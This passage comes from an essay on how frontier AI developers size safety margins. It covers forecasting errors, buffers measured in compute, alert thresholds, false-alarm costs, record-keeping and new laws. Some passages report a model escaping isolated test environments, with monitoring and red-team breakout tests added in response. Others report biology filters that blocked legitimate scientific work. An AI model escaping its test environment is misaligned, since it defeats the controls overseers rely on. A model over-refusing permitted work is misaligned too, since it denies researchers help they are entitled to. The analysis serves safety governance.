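Old evidence has limited value even if only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In their example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand trouble-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave for future work the case where the car's own software changes, which is the harder problem for AI developers.

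### Whether old errors apply to new models

New models differ from old ones in size, training methods and tools, so the next error may not come from the same distribution as past errors. For example, the older trend became a poor guide when reasoning models arrived in 2024. If errors are growing, the next one has more than a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding all n past errors, so the margin is less likely to cover it than stated.

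However, the method requires exchangeable errors, not exchangeable models. Models can become steadily more capable without any trend in forecasting errors, as long as forecasters allow for the growth. A developer can look for a trend by listing its errors in order of date and counting how often one is larger than all those before it. If the errors are exchangeable, the expected number of such records is

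1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 3.6 for 20 errors. Eight records would be strong evidence that the errors are growing. With only four or six errors, this check can detect very little.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) raises the same problem for engineers who use data from an old system to judge a new one. If they simply use Bayes' theorem to combine the data, they will be too certain. The paper recommends that experts estimate the effect of the change, and notes that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the information from the old system.

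A calculation shows why. The four errors from 2025 have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in log-odds, so their average has a standard error of 0.7 / √4 = 0.35. Suppose experts think that a new generation of models could shift the average error by about 0.5 in either direction. The combined uncertainty is

√(0.35² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.61.

With 400 independent past errors instead of four, it would still be 0.50. A larger archive can't remove doubt about the change.

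Developers can group past errors by type of risk, since an error about hacking is probably a better guide to the next hacking forecast than an error about mathematics. But only one of the four benchmark errors from 2025, the one on Cybench, concerns hacking, and a margin based on a single past error has just a 50% chance of covering the next error.

Developers can also give recent errors more weight, for example by replacing n with the sum of the weights. If an error loses half its weight every year, the four from 2025 now count as about two, the two from 2022 add only about 0.1, and the cover is 68%. A developer that wants 95% cover then has to add about 19 new errors every year, because old ones keep losing weight. If the errors change faster than the weights allow for, the true cover may still differ from the calculated figure.

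A third response is to widen the tails with Shlyakhter's correction, in which a larger u means experts have understated their uncertainty more. The table applies the correction to the 60% forecast, using the average error of +0.27 and the standard deviation of 0.7 from 2025. The last column shows the forecast at which a developer would have to act if the tier started at 80%.

| Margin | Intended cover | Score to plan for | Forecast at which to act |
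|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the four errors | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| Bell curve | 95% | 86% | 49% |
| Shlyakhter's correction, u = 1 | 95% | 94% | 27% |
| Shlyakhter's correction, u = 3 | 95% | 99% | 4% |

With u at 3, the developer would have to act on almost any forecast, so the forecast would hardly affect the decision. That value comes from long-range projections of population and energy use, and is probably too high for forecasts one year ahead. For those, 1 is a reasonable starting point, although the AI record is too short to confirm it. The standard deviation is also uncertain, because even if the errors follow a bell curve, four of them are compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6.

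The objection therefore shows that a margin based on past errors can't be guaranteed to be large enough 80% or 95% of the time for a new kind of model. It is a weaker reason to ignore those errors. A developer that plans for smaller errors than its forecasters have recently made needs evidence that its forecasts have improved.

### Correcting each link separately

Forecasters mostly underestimated what models could do but overestimated how much 2025 models would help novices in a laboratory. A developer that combined both kinds of error into one correction would get a misleading result.

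The error on Cybench was +1.03, and the error in forecasts of how many novices with AI models would succeed in the Active Site trial was −1.9. The average of the two is about −0.44.

| New estimate | With the combined correction | With its own correction |
|---|---|---|
| The model will score 60% on a hacking test | 49% | 81% |
| 20% of novices with the model will succeed in the laboratory | 14% | 4% |

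The combined correction moves the hacking forecast in the wrong direction and makes too small a change to the laboratory forecast. It might still correct the final estimate of biological risk if the two errors cancel. But risk tiers depend mainly on capability, so a developer could fail to recognize that a model has reached a tier even if its final estimate of harm was right.

The errors are unlikely to keep cancelling out, because the overestimate of harm may shrink as models give better advice, while forecasters continue to underestimate capability. A discount based on the biology trial would also make estimates of cyber risk too low, since a model can carry out a hacking attack without a novice's help.

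Separate corrections also fit the Code, which lists the sources of uncertainty separately. The evidence so far suggests the following treatment.

| Link | Past errors about danger | Reasonable correction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Mostly too low | Add the largest relevant error, or the growth expected before the next check |
| Capability test | More often too low | Add the largest gain that better elicitation has produced on a similar test |
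| Inference to harm | Too high for novices in the laboratory, with little evidence elsewhere | Don't reduce the estimate until a trial with current models supports it |
| Safeguards | Too low when an assumption was false | Include the chance of a flaw, with a backup claim |
| Verdict | One acknowledged underestimate | Include any remaining doubt about the argument as a whole |

This method is deliberately more cautious about lowering estimates than raising them. Lowering the laboratory estimate from 20% to 4% would rely on a single trial of models that developers have since replaced. If the lower estimate is wrong, the developer may remove safeguards it needs, whereas an unnecessary upward correction mostly wastes money and time.

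Separate margins can combine to produce more caution than a developer intends. In the earlier example with 10 attackers a year, a threefold margin on uplift and another on safeguards together raise the estimated risk ninefold. If each margin is large enough 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be too small only 0.25% of the time. But if a developer wants to be 95% sure that none of four margins is too small, without assuming independence, each has to be large enough 98.75% of the time. The largest-error method needs 79 past cases for each link to achieve that.

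A simulation avoids both extremes. The developer randomly draws one past error for each link, applies them all to its estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. It then uses the result that only 5% of the runs exceed. If the same cause could affect several links, the developer should draw their errors together. For example, a model that is unexpectedly good at hacking may also be better than expected at escaping its test environment, so treating those two errors as independent would make the margin too small.

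## Safety margins in use and the keeping of records

Anthropic once stated its safety margin as a number, but dropped it after about 13 months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their margins only in words. None of the three appears to have published a margin calculated from its own forecasting or testing errors, although experience has influenced some of their margins.

| Margin | Error it allows for | Stated size | Use of past errors |
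|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's buffer, 2023–2024 | Growth in capability before the next test | Sixfold growth in effective compute | None cited |
| Anthropic's retesting rule, 2024–2026 | Growth in capability before the next test | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months | Rushed tests led to a longer interval |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Growth in capability before the next test | None | Google can adjust them if progress speeds up |
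| OpenAI's treatment of doubtful cases | Tests that miss a capability | None | None cited |
| Margin in Anthropic's biology filter | Dangerous requests that look harmless | None | False alarms led to a narrower margin |

### Buffers measured in compute

Under its first policy, Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a risk tier. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both the computing power and the algorithms' efficiency counts as a ninefold increase. If a company with this buffer repeats its tests after every fourfold increase, growth between tests can reduce the buffer to a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5, which has to cover all other errors, including failure to draw out a model's full abilities.

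A buffer measured in compute also covers less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, the same buffer would last five months. Covering ten months would then take a 36-fold buffer.

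Anthropic could not show that it had kept to the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company then removed the figure from its policy, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

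In its place, Anthropic required an argument that the model was far enough from the tier, and a full retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training. Anthropic said the previous limit of three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. Extending the limit was a reasonable response to that experience, but it gives models more time to improve between tests. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

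Anthropic's current policy has no fixed compute rule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between, for instance when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly". Since July 2026, reports have been allowed to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so if no extra analysis appears, readers may have to rely on information that is seven months old.

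### Warnings set below the tier

Google DeepMind's safety margin is the gap between its early warnings, called "alert thresholds", and its risk tiers, called "critical capability levels". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model should trigger the warning if it or an improved version could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For some risks, Google also added lower "tracked" capability levels in April 2026, which call for proportionate safeguards.

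Google does not state the size of the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the gap is too small. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to correcting its margin for forecasting errors.

Google may also reset the alert threshold after a model triggers it, if it concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense after a false alarm. But if the testers failed to get the model's best performance, Google could shrink the margin because of the error the margin is meant to cover. Outsiders could judge these changes better if Google published each one with its reasons.

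Google sees less need to allow for weak elicitation when it assesses automated AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to use AI for this work, so its own rate of progress should show what its models can do. The argument wouldn't apply to biological weapons, since Google isn't trying to build them.

### Treating doubt as danger

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in the EU and California, promises "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The company also regards the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

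The size of this margin depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs before it rules something out. A company that requires 99% confidence will take precautions much more often than one that accepts 80%. OpenAI doesn't publish the level of confidence it requires.

The precautions can start long before release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at its "Critical" level even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of test results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It then paused all internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

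As models improve, companies will be able to rule out fewer of the thresholds a model might have crossed. Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out several for that model. Once every new model gets the same verdict, the verdict no longer distinguishes them, and the company needs a margin below the next tier.

Past failures have changed OpenAI's safeguards more visibly than its thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face break-in showed why the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures address the failure that OpenAI discovered, but they don't help it decide how much safety margin to leave for failures it hasn't thought of.

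### The cost of false alarms

The virology skill went unnoticed for 14 months and the biology filters were off for about 11 months, and errors like these are the argument for wide safety margins. Precautions also have drawbacks, which are the argument for narrower margins, and both Anthropic and OpenAI described some of them in 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that switched almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including requests for help interpreting lab results. After several weeks of work on the filter, Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). If the new filter still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier switches was unnecessary.

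Even after the update, Fable 5 did not answer questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work. Some of that work closely resembles preparation for an attack. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic defends the broad filter on the grounds that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

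OpenAI's precautions slowed its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one type of training for OpenAI's latest models and says the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Many Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of it too.

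In cybersecurity, delaying a model's release can itself increase risk, because defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Companies can reduce this risk by giving defenders access first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving access to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

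Strict rules can also misdirect a company's own safety work. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's efforts. This is the judgement of an insider who had pushed for the change for about a year.

False alarms are much easier to notice than missed dangers. Users complain within hours when a filter blocks a question about their blood test, but a company may take months to learn that a filter was off. A developer that adjusts its margin mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too small. Anthropic tried to avoid this by checking that the new filter still reacted to harmful requests, though such a check can't reveal a route that bypasses the filter.

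### Weighing the two kinds of cost

Safety margins are subject to the same rule as "cannot rule out" verdicts, which is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter would cost $40 million in delays and blocked work, and would prevent a loss of $8 billion if someone tried to misuse the model and would otherwise succeed. The developer should add the filter if the probability of this is above

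$40 million / $8 billion = 0.5%.

Its best estimate is 0.1%, which would not justify the filter. But it also sees a 5% chance that its safety argument is flawed, in which case it would put the probability at 10%. The total is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%,

so it should add the filter. If better engineering cut the filter's cost by 85%, to $6 million, the limit would fall to 0.075%, and even the best estimate would justify it. Work on reducing false alarms therefore makes it easier to afford a wide margin.

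The answer depends most on the size of the loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while a pandemic could cost trillions. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the limit is a thousand times lower. The company also pays most of the cost of its precautions, while other people would suffer most of the loss. If it counts only its own share, it will choose a smaller margin than the public would want.

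### What a usable record would need

To replace invented numbers like these with real ones, developers would have to record their estimates in a form that someone can check. They could start by registering predictions before each round of tests. For example, a company might write that it is 80% sure its next model will score between 55% and 70% on a hacking test, and send this to an auditor before running the test. A company that writes down its expectations only after seeing the result can easily persuade itself that it expected that result.

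Anthropic already does something similar for its safety work. It publishes a roadmap of goals and promises to grade its progress openly, and in April 2026 it reported that it had achieved two of the goals. It could also publish forecasts of its models' capabilities and grade them openly.

Developers would also need to state probabilities. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each of its four risk categories except manipulation. If these estimates are numerical, filing them with an auditor would take little extra work.

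Old tests are useful on new models if the tools, token budget and scoring stay the same. Otherwise a company can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. It also needs to use the same earlier models for every comparison. Zvi complains that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with one earlier model on some measures and another on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Running new tests on old models is just as valuable, since that is how SecureBio discovered how long a model's virology skills had gone unnoticed.

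Company risk reports should routinely include corrections to earlier ones. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss changes in safeguards, missed roadmap goals and some decisions about internal models, but it does not require Anthropic to check whether its earlier risk ratings were right. Anthropic corrected its February rating in August anyway, but a less candid company could follow the same policy and not mention the error.

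Finally, someone outside the company should score its earlier estimates. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers comment on a report's evidence and reasoning and say where they disagree, but they don't have to score earlier estimates. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass every year even if its estimates kept turning out wrong.

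A single company's record would still grow slowly. A company that published two to four Risk Reports a year, with one rating per risk in each, would take about five to ten years to collect the 19 errors needed for a 95% margin. Predictions of test scores would accumulate faster, and companies could pool them if they used the same tests and definitions.

### What existing laws will add

Several laws and agreements already require some of this information or soon will. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, gives the details for New York, as well as California's deadline for incident reports. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers Illinois. Reuters describes the White House timetable in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

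| Source of the duty | Start | What it adds to the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Already applies to signatories | Dated forecasts, risk estimates and reasons for changes | Public access to the full reports |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | The estimate that preceded each incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | The estimate that preceded each incident |
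| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large developers | No audits for another year |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors at six companies | Legal force, since the accord is voluntary |

The EU reports come closest to a usable record because they contain both estimates and later changes. However, they are more likely to show underestimates of danger than overestimates.

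Incident reports have a similar bias, because they cover failures but not times when a company feared a danger that didn't exist. They would be more useful if companies had to include in each one their earlier estimate for that kind of event. Without those estimates, a regulator that receives 20 reports can't tell whether the companies had expected two such incidents or 30.

Under the White House accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If auditors check only that these controls exist, they will learn little about how accurate the companies' risk estimates are. They could learn much more by choosing a sample of last year's estimates and comparing it with what happened.

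### Penalties and vague claims

Penalties for wrong estimates could make developers more careful, but could also lead them to write estimates that nobody can prove wrong. As Stelling and colleagues note, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise an "appropriate" margin rather than a specific one, such as a sixfold buffer, because the vaguer promise is almost impossible to break.

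Fines can't be the main cause of the vagueness. Most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions when Stelling and colleagues did their review, before the law took effect. But the law gives companies little reason to become more precise. Anthropic and OpenAI also each keep a legal compliance document separate from their safety policy, so they can make more ambitious promises in the policy, where breaking one is less likely to lead to a fine.

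GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's decision to drop a buffer it couldn't measure. But it doesn't justify leaving out estimates altogether, since a company can publish a forecast without promising it will come true.

One remedy is to penalise missing numbers instead of wrong ones. If a company honestly states a probability p, and its belief is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is

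p(1 − p),

which is never higher than 0.25. A regulator could give every missing probability a score of 0.25 and publish the results. A well-calibrated company would then never expect to do worse by stating a number, and would usually expect to do better.

Companies may be less well calibrated than that. The people who forecast OpenAI's risk levels for AI Digest scored 0.26, slightly worse than the score this rule would have given them for making no forecast. A default score of 0.5 would give even fairly poor forecasters a reason to make forecasts. The regulator or auditor would also have to choose the questions, because a company that chose its own could get an excellent score by predicting events that were almost certain.
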